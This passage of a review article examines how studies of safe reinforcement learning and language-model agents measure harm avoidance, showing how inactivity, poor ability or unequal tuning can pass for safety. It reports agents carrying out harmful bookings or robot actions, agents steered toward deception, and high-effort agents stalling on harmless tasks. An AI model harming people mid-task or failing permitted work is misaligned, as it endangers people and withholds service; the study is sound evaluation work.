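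A task can be safe with one learner that ignores cost but not with another. Tomilin and colleagues also tested SAC, another standard algorithm that ignores cost, and it exceeded the limit on the same level of Humanoid Height. A researcher who wants to exclude tasks that pose no danger therefore has to check them with the outcome-only learner used in the comparison.

### Safe through care or through inactivity

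PPOLag is safe in 23 of the 24 settings, but its rewards are often low. At the hardest level, it earns about half of PPO's reward in its best task and nothing in its worst. A safe learner must lose some reward if the most rewarding behaviour is dangerous, but PPOLag's rewards could also be low because it simply does less.

A caution-matched control for robots would run the PPO robot in only some episodes and leave it switched off in the others, with a reward and cost of zero. If PPO's average cost is 100 and the target is 25, running the robot in a quarter of the episodes meets the target and gives a quarter of the reward. The last column below shows the result of this calculation for level 3, with the share of episodes chosen so that the average cost equals PPOLag's.

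| Task, level 3 | PPO: reward | PPO: cost | PPOLag: reward | PPOLag: cost | Part-time PPO: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 25.7 | 192.7 | 7.0 | 18.8 | 2.5 |
| Point Push | 49.5 | 461.3 | 5.8 | 24.9 | 2.7 |
| Point Circle | 127.5 | 99.4 | 53.5 | 18.7 | 24.0 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 2,583 | 606.5 | 844 | 14.5 | 62 |
| Humanoid Height | 3,868 | 53.8 | 1,984 | 6.2 | 446 |
| Reacher Reach | 206.2 | 105.6 | 18.5 | 23.1 | 45.1 |
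| Walker Pathway | 11,025 | 36.7 | 2,076 | 14.8 | 4,446 |
| Spider Lift | 15.6 | 135.9 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

In the top five tasks, PPOLag earns at least twice as much reward as the part-time robot for the same harm, so it must be doing something more selective than staying idle. In the bottom three, the part-time robot does better, so although PPOLag is safe there too, its safety shouldn't be credited to skill at avoiding danger. Staying safe doesn't always require such a low reward. In Reacher Reach, where a robot arm has to touch a target without crossing hazards, FOCOPS earns 125 within the same limit.

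FOCOPS has a similar problem. Tomilin and colleagues report that it barely learns on level 1 of Spider Lift, Walker Pathway and Humanoid Velocity, and that its rewards are even lower at the higher levels. Yet it counts as safe at all three levels of these tasks, which account for nine of the 20 settings in which it is safe. Episodes in these tasks end when the robot falls, so a robot that keeps falling early has little time to accumulate cost.

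The clearest sign of selective avoidance comes from Point Goal at level 1. Tomilin and colleagues plot one episode for each method. PPO drives straight through hazards on its way between goals, while CRPO goes around most of them. PPO reaches 33 goals and CRPO reaches 31. A robot that was safer only because it moved less would have reached far fewer. Two episodes are weak evidence, but the averages show the same pattern. CRPO has an average reward of 33.2 and cost of 24.8, compared with 36.6 and 100.4 for PPO. A PPO robot that was active only long enough to match CRPO's cost would have a reward of only 9.0.

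### Unequal tuning

All these rewards depend on settings that have nothing to do with harm. One is PPO's clip, which limits how far a single update can change the probability of an action. Another is the entropy coefficient, a bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied. Tomilin and colleagues started from settings that other researchers had tuned for walking robots with no cost limit, and then changed one setting at a time. These are the rewards on level 1 of Point Push:

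| Settings | PPOLag | PPOPID | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| Clip of 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 | has no clip |
| Entropy coefficient of 0.02 instead of 0.005 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 29.3 |

FOCOPS is well ahead with the original settings but well behind with a smaller clip, and none of the other settings that Tomilin and colleagues tried takes it above 71. The higher entropy coefficient helps three methods and hurts FOCOPS, so giving every method the same settings does not tune them equally well.

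The costs in all these tests are between 24.2 and 25.9. On the other tasks in the search, PPOLag, PPOPID and FOCOPS also keep cost close to the limit with most settings, and tuning mostly changes how much reward they earn. P3O is less reliable, with costs of up to 49.8 on Reacher Reach, but that is still well below PPO's 84.8 there. The finding that these four methods do less harm than PPO is therefore fairly robust, but estimates of how much reward they give up for safety are much less reliable.

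PPO was not part of this search. With a clip of 0.1, PPOLag earns more on Point Push than PPO does in the main comparison (81 against 64.5), with about a ninth of PPO's cost. PPO might gain just as much from the smaller clip, so this result doesn't show that harm awareness improves performance. PPO also seems to fall short of maximising reward on level 2 of Point Goal, where it has a reward of 30 and a cost of 97, while PPOSauté has a reward of 61 and a cost of 127. PPOSauté took little notice of the hazards there, so twice PPO's reward was available without avoiding them. Because PPO leaves so much reward uncollected, comparing other learners with it is a poor way to measure how much reward a learner gives up to be safe.

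A single setting can determine whether a harm-aware learner reduces harm. PPOSauté has a discount factor for its safety budget. On Point Goal, a value of 0.95 gives a reward of 36.9 and a cost of 99.8, much like PPO, while a value of 0.999 gives a reward of −0.6 and a cost of 0.2. The main comparison used 0.99, so PPOSauté's poor results there may be due more to that value than to the idea of a visible safety budget.

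Few experiments search settings as widely as CRAX, and the search often favours the new method. *SB-TRPO* (2025) leaves competing methods at a software library's default settings but tries a range of values for its own new setting. It then uses the chosen value for all tasks, which limits the advantage. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) is fairer to its competitors, since it tries six penalty sizes for one of them and selects the size that gives the fewest violations. But the outcome-only version of the same learner has no penalty to choose, so it gets only one attempt.

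### Copying recorded behaviour

The learners in CRAX have to do harm before they can learn to avoid it. On Point Push and Point Circle, all four constrained methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked noticeably exceeded the limit during training. That doesn't matter in a simulation but would with a real robot, so researchers also train learners on fixed recordings. They do the same with hospital records, but here they can test the result in the simulator afterwards.

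The simplest way to learn from recordings is behaviour cloning, which ignores both reward and cost. The program adjusts the policy until it gives a high probability to the recorded actions in each state. If robots in one position turned left 70 times and right 30 times, the clone turns left about 70% of the time. Bista recommends behaviour cloning as the first baseline in any study with fixed data. The method is stable because it never has to estimate how good unrecorded actions are, but it cannot easily become better than the behaviour it copies.

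A clone has no harm signal, but the researcher can use one to choose which recorded episodes it copies. One version copies every episode, another copies only those within the cost limit, and a third copies only those above it. All three versions use the same program, so any difference in harm must come from the data.

Most experiments of this kind use DSRL, a collection of more than 75,000 recorded episodes from 38 tasks. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, made the recordings by training harm-aware algorithms with a wide range of cost limits. A policy trained to copy all the data therefore imitates a mixture of careful and reckless harm-aware learners, so a harm signal has indirectly influenced it. The researchers divide each policy's cost by the limit, so a score below 1 is safe, and scale rewards so that the lowest and highest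 recorded for each task are 0 and 100.

The same group made an early comparison of cloned data. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a harm-aware method, CDT, and tested it on five tasks against clones and against older harm-aware methods. These are some of the averages:

| Policy | Reward | Cost | Tasks within the limit |
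|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 | 5 |
| Clone of safe episodes | 71.0 | 0.39 | 5 |
| Clone of all episodes | 78.8 | 1.03 | 3 |
| Clone of risky episodes | 84.5 | 3.29 | 0 |
| CPQ (harm-aware) | 75.9 | 2.84 | 3 |
| BCQ-Lag (harm-aware) | 79.5 | 2.67 | 0 |

The policy trained to copy safe episodes does less harm than any other policy in the table, including three that use the cost in training. CDT scores 12 points higher, but over half of that difference comes from one task, in which a drone must fly fast between two boundaries.

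Newer methods have improved reward much more than safety. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports results for all 38 tasks. Each entry below gives the average reward, then the average cost.

| Tasks | Clone of all episodes | Clone of safe episodes | Boundary-to-Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (21) | 46 / 3.03 | 34 / 0.75 | 42 / 0.73 |
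| Bullet Safety Gym (8) | 64 / 3.36 | 52 / 0.82 | 62 / 0.50 |
| MetaDrive, a driving simulator (9) | 42 / 2.06 | 18 / 0.58 | 72 / 0.62 |
| Tasks within the limit | 7 of 38 | 31 of 38 | 35 of 38 |

The clone is safe on 31 tasks when it copies only safe episodes, compared with 7 when it copies unsafe ones too. The new, more elaborate method is safe on four more. Copying only safe episodes accounts for nearly all of the improvement in average cost in two of the three groups, and about nine tenths of it in Bullet Safety Gym. The new method's main advantage is that it stays safe without the safe-only clone's large loss of reward.

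Comparisons between published methods are less certain than those between clones. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025) reports an average reward of 53 and a cost of 0.55 for its method, TraC, on the driving tasks. Su and colleagues report a reward of 35 and a cost of 0.05 for TraC on the same tasks. Unequal tuning is one possible reason.

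### Selecting data or weighing harm

If copying safe episodes is nearly as safe as a harm-aware method, the harm label may work mainly by selecting data, without the learner having learned to weigh reward against harm. It is hard to tell which is happening because many harm-aware methods include a selection step. Su and colleagues point out that cloning safe episodes, TraC and their own method all begin by picking out the safe episodes. When they removed this step from their own method, its cost rose markedly and often exceeded the limit.

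An experiment by Liu and colleagues separates the two roles of the label. They used a Decision Transformer, which works like a language model but predicts the next action from recent states, recent actions and a target for the remaining reward. In one version, it also received a target for the remaining cost. In another, it received no information about cost, but the researchers first deleted the episodes that combined a high reward with a cost above the limit. The averages for the two tasks in which they tried all the versions are:

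| Version | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All episodes, no cost information | 72.6 | 3.58 |
| All episodes, with a cost target | 82.0 | 2.88 |
| Tempting unsafe episodes deleted, no cost information | 72.6 | 0.97 |
| CDT | 76.7 | 0.71 |

Giving the learner cost information reduced harm by a fifth. Deleting the tempting episodes reduced harm by almost three quarters with no loss of reward, even though the learner still ignored harm. Two other outcome-only learners also became much safer after the deletion, but lost some reward.

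CDT does better than the deletion on both counts, partly because its training has another way of steering it towards safe data. The training adds requests for more reward than the recordings show to be possible at a given cost, and pairs each with the most rewarding safe episode. Without these extra examples, CDT's average cost over the five tasks rises from 0.72 to 1.54. Making CDT choose actions without randomness gives an even higher average cost of 4.55, mainly because of one task. Removing randomness doesn't change the harm information, so even a large difference in harm in an ablation need not involve the harm signal.

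Boundary-to-Region discards the unsafe episodes, then changes the cost labels of the rest so that every episode appears to start with the full budget. With a limit of 10, an episode with a total cost of 4 would normally start with the label 4 and move to 3 after one unit of harm. The method changes these labels to 10 and 9. The labels still show when harm occurs, but the starting label no longer shows which episodes caused less of it. Su and colleagues found that removing this step raised the cost in nearly all tasks. A learner can therefore become safer with less information about harm, if the remaining labels match the ones it will receive in use.

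*DexDICE* (2026) relies most heavily on selection. It uses cost and reward only to pick ten safe and ten high-reward episodes from each dataset. The learner then trains on these examples and the full recordings, without reward or cost. It still meets the cost limit in 31 of 38 tasks, and in 19 it has the highest reward among the safe methods.

Examples of what not to do seem to add something that copying good behaviour cannot supply. Gong and colleagues compared the full TraC method, which learns from desirable episodes (safe ones with high rewards) and also learns to avoid undesirable ones, with versions trained on only one kind of episode. Desirable episodes alone gave high rewards and fairly low costs, but the full method did best in the three tasks they tried. The version trained only on undesirable episodes earned very little reward and sometimes had very high costs.

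*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained to copy purely safe behaviour can still give some probability to states outside its training data. Even a small probability adds up over an episode. If the policy has a 1% chance at each step of straying into an unfamiliar situation, it will do so at least once in 87% of 200-step episodes, and the safe data doesn't show how to get back.

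An expert may also have information that its copy lacks. In *RT-Safe* (2026), an expert program used hidden information from the simulator to plan routes without collisions. A clone of the expert succeeded in 87.5% of trials. A policy built on the same model, but trained by reinforcement learning on the expert's data and additional recordings, succeeded equally often with 3.4 times fewer collisions. Copying a careful expert can therefore leave avoidable harm, but the result does not show that a harm signal caused the reduction in collisions, because the two policies differed in both training method and data.

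A clone trained only on safe episodes has less data than one trained on all episodes, and it usually loses the most ambitious behaviour along with the most harmful. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) controls for both differences by training other clones on the same number of episodes, chosen at random, by reward, or from those with the lowest reward. If the clone trained on random episodes were as safe as the one trained on safe episodes, the harm label would be irrelevant. If the clone trained on the lowest-reward episodes were as safe, the label would mainly be marking episodes in which the robot attempts little, which a researcher could select without measuring harm.

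These clones can't show whether a learner weighs harm, because a clone of safe episodes always follows the limit used to select its data. Changing the limit after training is a better test. Liu and colleagues gave CDT a range of cost targets without retraining it, and its actual cost rose and fell with the target while staying below it. A clone that received the target as an extra input also adapted, but only within the range of costs in the recordings. With targets above that range, the clone's cost rose sharply in one task and its reward dropped in the others, while CDT's cost levelled off and its reward held up.

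## Text games with reward-seeking, conscience-guided and random agents

A simulated robot does harm by touching a hazard, which a program can detect from the robot's position, but harm in a text adventure depends on what an action means. The player reads a description of a scene, types a command such as "take lamp" and reads what happens next. Taking the lamp is theft only if it belongs to someone else. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) labelled the harmful actions in 25 such games from the 1980s so that they could score the agents (programs) that play them.

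A team of students spent six months on the labelling and read more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code. Each harmful action has a degree from 1 to 3, where being rude counts as 1, stealing as 2 and killing a person as 3. An agent's harm score is the sum of these degrees over an episode, counting only harm to others. The labels cover anything that is bad in some respect, even if something else justifies it, so winning may require some harm. Along the routes that human experts take through the games, 17.2% of the actions that earn points are harmful.

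### A ban on actions that look harmful

The base agent is an outcome-only learner. At each step, a small language model proposes commands, and a network trained on the game's points chooses among them. The steered agent works the same way, except that a second language model, trained on short moral examples, rates every proposed command. If the rating passes a threshold, the agent subtracts β = 10 from the command's Q-value, which in practice rules it out. A third agent applies the same penalty but uses the true labels instead of the model's ratings.

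The random agent uses an untrained network to choose among the same proposals. Because the proposals come from a model trained on human play, and the untrained network may arbitrarily favour some of them, the agent isn't quite random in the usual sense.

Each agent plays every game from five starting positions, with at most 100 actions per episode. Completion is the share of the remaining points that the agent earns.

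| Agent | Completion | Harm per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.88% | 2.75 |
| Base | 3.68% | 3.13 |
| Steered by the morality model | 3.64% | 1.90 |
| Steered by the true labels | 3.52% | 0.13 |
| Human expert | 100% | 14.12 |

Steering the agent with the morality model lowers harm by 39% with almost no loss of completion. The paper's text gives 64%, which is roughly how much *more* harm the base agent does than the steered one. Harm falls in 22 of the 25 games, but two of them, Starcross and Moonmist, account for about half of the average reduction. Without those two, harm falls by about a quarter. In Starcross, the base agent has a harm score of 10.76 but earns no points, so its harm there is not a by-product of progress in the game.

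### Stopping the base agent early

Equal completion rules out an agent that does nothing, but not one that becomes passive partway through an episode. Both agents earn most of their points early, while harm builds up at a nearly constant rate. An agent that did little after its first successes would therefore keep most of its points and do much less harm.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested for this by calculating what each agent's completion and harm would have been if it had stopped after one action, two actions, and so on up to the limit. This gives a curve for each agent. The steered agent's curve is better, with less harm than the base agent could achieve by stopping early.

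The steered agent's advantage looks much larger when the agents are compared at equal completion than at equal harm. If the base agent did harm at a constant rate, it would reach the steered agent's total of 1.90 after about 61% of its actions. By then it would probably have earned most of its points, so the steered agent's lead in completion at equal harm may be small. To reach 3.64% completion, however, the base agent needs nearly the whole episode and does about 3.1 units of harm.

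The control matches the number of actions the agents take but not the kinds of action. The steered agent could use all 100 actions and spend more of them looking around, away from the people and objects it might harm. A caution-matched policy for this task would ban as many proposed commands as the steered agent does, but choose at random which ones to ban. If that policy did as little harm as the steered agent, the morality model's judgement would have contributed nothing to the reduction in harm.

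Another of the paper's experiments comes close to such a test. The researchers replaced the morality model with one trained to rate how pleasant a situation is. Given one harmful and one harmless action, the pleasantness model rates the harmful one as worse 59.4% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the morality model and 50% for guessing. The researchers set both models' thresholds to flag 10% of harmless actions by mistake. The pleasantness model lowered harm from 3.13 to 2.44, the morality model lowered it to 1.90, and using the true labels lowered it to 0.13. Harm fell as the information improved, which is good evidence that the information matters. But the researchers didn't test a model that only guesses, so some of the drop from 3.13 to 2.44 could come from banning commands, whether or not they were harmful.

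### True labels as an upper limit

The agent with the true labels shows how much harm a perfect morality model could prevent with the same ban. It does 3.00 units less harm than the base agent, and the morality model achieves 41% of that reduction. The remaining 0.13 units come from situations that the underlying agent cannot avoid. A very low score is expected because the same labels steer and score this agent. The result therefore measures how much harm is avoidable in the games, but does not test whether the labels are right.

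Perfect information about which actions are harmful helped much less when Hendrycks and colleagues used it to penalise those actions than when they used it to ban them. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each harmful action reduced harm by 60%, to 1.26, whereas banning these actions reduced it by 96%. They tried only this one size of penalty, so a larger one might have done better.

The limit also applies only to the small part of each game that these agents can play. Avoiding harm barely reduces their progress, but they earn less than 4% of the available score. Going further without causing harm may be harder, as the human experts' score of 14.12 suggests.

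### Harm relative to random choice

In 2023, Pan and colleagues introduced MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text games in which the player picks from a list of actions instead of typing commands. Its labels include deception, killing, stealing and power-seeking. Harm scores are scaled so that the random agent's average over 1,000 playthroughs is 100, so a score of 80 means a fifth less harm than random choice.

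In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the main types of agent on ten of the games. The reward-trained agent learns to play each game from the points it scores. The agent with an artificial conscience learns the same way, but is penalised for actions that a separate model rates as harmful. The language-model agents are not trained on the games and choose actions based on a written description. Pan and colleagues had used GPT-4 for these agents, but Mujtaba and colleagues used LLaMA 2 7B, a much smaller model.

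| Agent | Points | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0% | 100 |
| Reward-trained | 29.7% | 162 |
| Reward-trained with artificial conscience | 27.7% | 106 |
| Language model | 12.8% | 104 |
| Language model told to be moral | 12.4% | 97 |

The reward-trained agent scores 62 points higher on harm than the random agent. Adding the artificial conscience removes 56 of those points and keeps 93% of the agent's game points. The agent still scores more than twice as many game points as the random agent, so playing badly cannot explain its lower harm. Playing badly might explain the language-model agents' results, since they are close to the random agent on both harm and game points. An agent that plays no better than chance gives little evidence about how it would behave if it could pursue a goal.

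Averaging these relative scores can also mislead. Suppose random choice causes ten violations in one game and one in another, while an agent causes ten and three. Relative to random choice, the agent scores 100 in the first game and 300 in the second, for an average of 200, although it caused 13 violations in total and random choice caused 11. The reward-trained agent's results vary widely between games. Its average score for killing is 162, with a standard deviation of 190, so a few games may account for most of its excess harm.

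### Steering towards harm and away from it

Mujtaba and colleagues also propose a way to make a reward-trained agent safer without retraining it. They train a classifier to recognise one type of violation, then mix its preferences with the agent's:

probability of an action = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifier's probability.

The steering strength α ranges from 0, where the agent alone chooses actions, to 1, where neither the agent nor game points affect the choice. The classifier normally favours actions that look free of the violation, but the researchers also reversed the method to favour the violation. In the table, the results for all violations are averages over versions that each target one type, and the deception scores come from the versions that target deception.

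| α | Points, steering away | All violations, steering away | All violations, steering towards | Deception, steering away | Deception, steering towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.7% | 162 | 162 | 142 | 142 |
| 0.2 | 19.2% | 106 | 108 | 92 | 111 |
| 0.4 | 16.7% | 102 | 109 | 84 | 128 |
| 0.6 | 14.9% | 99 | 110 | 78 | 137 |
| 0.8 | 13.0% | 96 | 110 | 71 | 159 |
| 1 | 11.9% | 95 | not reported | 65 | not reported |

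In the columns for steering away, violations fall sharply as α rises, but steering an agent *towards* violations at α = 0.2 also cuts their total number by a third. Even deception falls when the classifier favours it. This is probably because the classifier disrupts the agent's pursuit of points. At α = 0.2 it supplies about a fifth of the probability behind every decision, so over a long game the agent will almost certainly leave the route it learned. Most of the fall in total violations therefore has little to do with avoiding harm.

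The direction of steering does matter for the violation that the classifier targets. At α = 0.8, deception is 71 in one direction and 159 in the other. At α = 1, the steered agent earns as many points as the random agent, so the two can be compared directly. The steered agent deceives 35% less and kills about half as much, but its total violations are only 5% lower. The researchers could measure selective avoidance at intermediate strengths by mixing the reward-trained agent with random choice in the same proportions.

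The classifiers also raise many false alarms. The reported scores for killing imply that the classifier catches 94% of cases, but only about one in nine of its alarms is correct. An agent steered away from killing therefore mostly avoids actions that the classifier has wrongly flagged.

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms the artificial conscience on ethical behaviour. At α = 0.5, their steered agent commits slightly fewer total violations (100 against 106) but earns 44% fewer game points.

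The comparison also includes an agent with the true labels, which earns 13.1% of the points and has 82 violations. It is a less useful upper limit than the one in Jiminy Cricket because each version minimises only one type of violation, so an agent could reach a total lower than 82. Its points are also close to the random agent's, so it doesn't show how well an agent could play while avoiding harm. Each version scores much lower on the type it targets, for example 34 for deception, but not zero, partly because some scenes offer only harmful options.

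### Harmless because it gets nowhere

A random agent can do harm by blundering, or avoid harm because it never reaches the situations where harm is possible. Jiminy Cricket contains examples of both. In Deadline, a detective game, the random agent has a harm score of 6.92 and earns almost no reward, the base agent has a harm score of 4.52, and the human expert solves the whole case without harming anyone. In Infidel, the harm scores are 0.04 for the random agent, 0.23 for the base agent and 4.80 for the human expert.

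The average over all 25 games mixes these two effects. On that average, the base agent does more harm than the random one (3.13 against 2.75), which suggests that pursuing points makes an agent more harmful. Without Starcross and Moonmist, the base agent does slightly less harm than the random one (2.53 against 2.60).

Low ability can make a language model look safe in the same way. In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had 22 language models play the 25 Jiminy Cricket games for up to 500 steps each. Without hints, Meta's Llama 4 Scout had the lowest harm score, 7.4, but it also made the least progress, 4.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a harm score of 17.2 and made nearly eight times as much progress. Llama 4 Scout may have scored low because it is careful, or only because it rarely got far enough to do harm.

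Developers and the public may use such scores to compare models. The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index ranks leading models by their average on six tests, including MACHIAVELLI and the harm score from TextQuests, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. A model that plays badly could therefore get a better safety ranking without being more careful.

### Harm per episode, per step and per point

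Researchers often try to correct for differences in activity or ability by dividing harm by a measure of one or the other. The choice of measure can completely change how the agents rank. The table below adds NAIL, an agent in Jiminy Cricket that explores using hand-written rules and plays for 300 steps instead of 100. The middle column assumes that every episode ran to its step limit.

| Agent | Harm per episode | Harm per 100 steps | Harm per 1% completed |
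|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.75 | 2.75 | 3.12 |
| NAIL | 2.59 | 0.86 | 2.96 |
| Base | 3.13 | 3.13 | 0.85 |
| Steered by the morality model | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0.52 |

NAIL does more harm than the steered agent per episode, less than half as much per step, and almost six times as much per 1% of the game completed. The base agent is the most harmful of the four per episode and per step, but the second least harmful per 1% completed. Human experts do more harm per step than any of these agents and far more per episode, but only 0.14 per 1% completed.

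In MACHIAVELLI, the reward-trained agent commits about twice as many violations as the agent with the true labels, but dividing violations by points earned makes it look better. It has 5.5 violations per percentage point earned, compared with 6.3 for the agent with the true labels, 3.8 for the agent with the artificial conscience, and 8.3 for the random agent.

Harm per point is a suitable measure when someone will finish the task whichever agent they use, because it estimates the total harm done in finishing it. The ratio becomes unstable when an agent scores almost no points. The random agent does the least harm when it starts 60% of the way through the Jiminy Cricket games, with a harm score of 1.72. But it completes only 0.15% of what remains, so its harm per 1% completed is 11.66, the highest for any starting point.

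Harm per step avoids that problem, and Phan and colleagues recommend it for comparing episodes of different lengths. It still depends on when the episode ends, because the rate of harm can change. After 500 steps without hints, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly lower harm score than GPT-5 (15.9 against 17.2), but after 800 steps its score was much higher (39.8 against 26.2). Per 100 steps, GPT-5's harm hardly changed, from 3.4 to 3.3, while Gemini's rose from 3.2 to 5.0. Gemini did most of its harm in the last 300 steps, when its progress increased by only 2.2 percentage points. A curve of harm against progress, like the one in the early-stopping control, would show such a change, which any single ratio would hide.

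## Language-model agents that are told about a harm or trained to avoid it

In the MACHIAVELLI comparison, one language model played both with and without an instruction to be moral. The instruction was the only difference, but the model played too badly for the result to mean much. This kind of comparison is far more informative with more capable agents.

### One booking in five versions

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests computer-use agents, which are language models that operate a computer using screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. In one task, the user asks the agent to deal with an email in which a colleague requests a spa session for Mei Lin. According to her client record, she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The session is in a 40 °C hot tub. No page mentions a danger, so the agent has to combine the two facts to recognise it.

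There are 600 such scenarios, each in five versions. In the first, the harm is visible only on screen. The second is a harmless twin in which one fact is different (the water is at 32 °C), so the same booking is safe. The other three change nothing in the first version except to add a sentence that states the pregnancy, the advice and the temperature. In one the user writes the sentence, in another the user quotes it from the colleague, and in the third the colleague includes it in the email. The website's log shows whether the agent confirmed the dangerous booking, so nobody has to interpret what the agent did.

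General-purpose open-weight and flagship models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Max carried out 70.9–91.6% of the on-screen harms when they did not write out their reasoning before each action, and 17.5–51.9% when they did. When the user stated the hazard, the range across both settings was 1.1–22.0%.

### What the harmless twins rule out

An agent might avoid a dangerous booking because it cannot use the booking form, or because it refuses most requests. Either problem would also lower its completion rate on the twin tasks, but these models completed 91.8–99.6% of them.

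The twins also allow a comparison that controls for general caution. An agent that could not tell the two versions apart would confirm the booking equally often in both, so each agent's completion rate on the twins is the harm rate to expect if it did not selectively avoid harm. The last column below subtracts the actual harm rate from this expected rate.

| Agent | On-screen harm | Harm stated by user | Twins completed | Selective avoidance |
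|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, no reasoning | 91.6% | 10.9% | 99.6% | 8.0 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max, reasoning | 47.3% | 1.6% | 95.3% | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no reasoning | 78.0% | 7.4% | 99.1% | 21.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reasoning | 51.9% | 2.1% | 98.0% | 46.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 45.8% | 50.7% | 60.0% | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 78.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0.2% | 0.0% | 41.8% | 41.6 |
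| GPT-6.1-sol, low effort | 3.6% | 0.0% | 83.6% | 80.0 |
| GPT-6.1-sol, high effort | 0.2% | 0.0% | 24.2% | 24.0 |

UI-TARS, a small model trained specifically for computer use, does slightly less harm than Qwen3.8-Max with reasoning, but mostly because it fails at the task. It does no better when the user states the hazard.

The two GPT-6.1-sol rows show the opposite problem. High effort looks safer than low effort by harm rate alone, at 0.2%, but the high-effort agent kept cycling until it ran out of steps in 93% of the harmful tasks and failed to finish 74.7% of the twins. Zhou and colleagues therefore attribute the low harm rate to not finishing. This explains most of the result but not all of it, because an agent that failed this often regardless of the hazard would still have carried out about 24% of the harms. The low-effort agent avoided harm much more selectively, despite its higher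 harm rate.

In another check, only the fact about the person was removed and the dangerous item remained. Agents confirmed the booking in 98–100% of runs, which rules out a general wariness of items such as hot tubs.

### Information or a hint about what the user wants

A user who mentions the pregnancy and the hot water gives the agent two facts and also shows concern about them. The agent may stop because it now has information about the danger, or because it infers that the user would want it to stop.

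Agents that reason often seem to recognise a harm without being told about it. Zhou and colleagues showed models the pages from their own tasks and asked whether to proceed. With reasoning, the models answered "stop" for 90–97% of the harmful tasks and 9–15% of their harmless twins. Yet when acting on those pages, they carried out 18–51% of the harms, and they had answered "stop" for 81–89% of those. For such agents, the user's sentence must do more than supply missing information. Without reasoning, the models were much worse at telling the versions apart, answering "stop" for 62–73% of the harmful tasks and 38–44% of the twins, so the facts in the sentence may matter more for them.

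A general request for care that names no hazard gives a rough idea of how much a hint can reduce harm. Zhou and colleagues added a sentence to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives before the task) asking it to check the screen for anything unsafe. Harm fell by about 22 points both with and without reasoning, while the share of twins completed fell by 3 to 5 points. A warning from the user that named the hazard lowered harm by 49 points with reasoning and 71 without. The general request therefore had roughly a third to a half of the warning's effect, though the two were also placed in different parts of the agent's instructions.

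Where the warning stands turns out to matter a great deal. These are the harm rates for two builds of the DeepSeek model:

| Who gives the warning, and where | V4.1, no reasoning | V4.1, reasoning | Build 1017, no reasoning | Build 1017, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 78.0% | 51.9% | 70.9% | 15.2% |
| Colleague, in the email | 58.3% | 16.4% | 54.7% | 7.4% |
| Colleague, quoted in the user's instruction | 14.4% | 1.9% | 26.1% | 0.2% |
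| User, in the instruction | 7.6% | 2.2% | 17.0% | 0.9% |

Moving the colleague's sentence from the email to the instruction lowers harm by 7 to 44 points, while changing the speaker from the colleague to the user changes it by at most 9 points. This doesn't show that placement alone reduces harm, because a user who quotes a warning presumably takes it seriously.

A more ordinary explanation is that the agent no longer has the email available when it decides. It keeps the instruction as text throughout the task, but sees the email only as an image and keeps only the two previous screenshots. Zhou and colleagues paused some runs on the last page before confirmation and asked whether the booking should go ahead. Agents answered "stop" in 29–45% of harmful tasks when the fact about the person was in the website's record on the screen, but in only 2–14% when they had read it in the email several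 screens earlier. A warning in the instruction may work largely because the agent still has its text when it decides.

Another experiment replaced the safety limit with a budget limit in 47 of the 150 rules behind the scenarios. Agents broke an on-screen budget in 100% of runs without reasoning and 92.6% with it. When the user stated the budget, these rates fell to 61.0% and 38.5%. Without reasoning, stating a safety limit reduced violations by 35.5 points more than stating a budget did, so agents were not simply obeying whatever the user mentioned. With reasoning there was no clear difference, but the experiment could hardly have shown a larger reduction for safety limits. Agents broke on-screen safety limits in only 52.6% of runs, so stating them could reduce violations by at most 52.6 points, while stating the budget reduced them by 54 points.

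A sixth version of each task would test the hint more directly. The user would add an equally detailed sentence to the harmless twin, saying that Mei should avoid water above 38 °C and that the pool is at 32 °C. An agent that used this information would make the booking, while one that took any mention of pregnancy as a sign of worry would stop. In the existing versions, no agent refused after reading only the user's warning. Agents opened the pages first and stopped once the pages confirmed the danger, which suggests that they use the content of the warning.

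### Telling a robot that the scene is real

Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, give twelve language models control of a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. The models receive camera images and reply with commands, such as to pick something up at a given point. In 91 scenes, carrying out the instruction causes harm, for example because a cat is in the way of a microwave door. These tasks can't be completed safely, so the right response is to refuse. In another 12 scenes, the instructions call for similar actions with nothing at risk.

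Ten of the twelve models judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions risky when asked, but only Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon refused more than 70% of them when controlling the robot. Across all twelve models, 27.3% of the hazardous episodes ended in refusal, 37.4% in harm and the rest in failure. In some cases, low ability again looks like safety. For example, Qwen3-VL-235B caused harm in only 2.9% of episodes, but it completed just 8.3% of the safe scenes.

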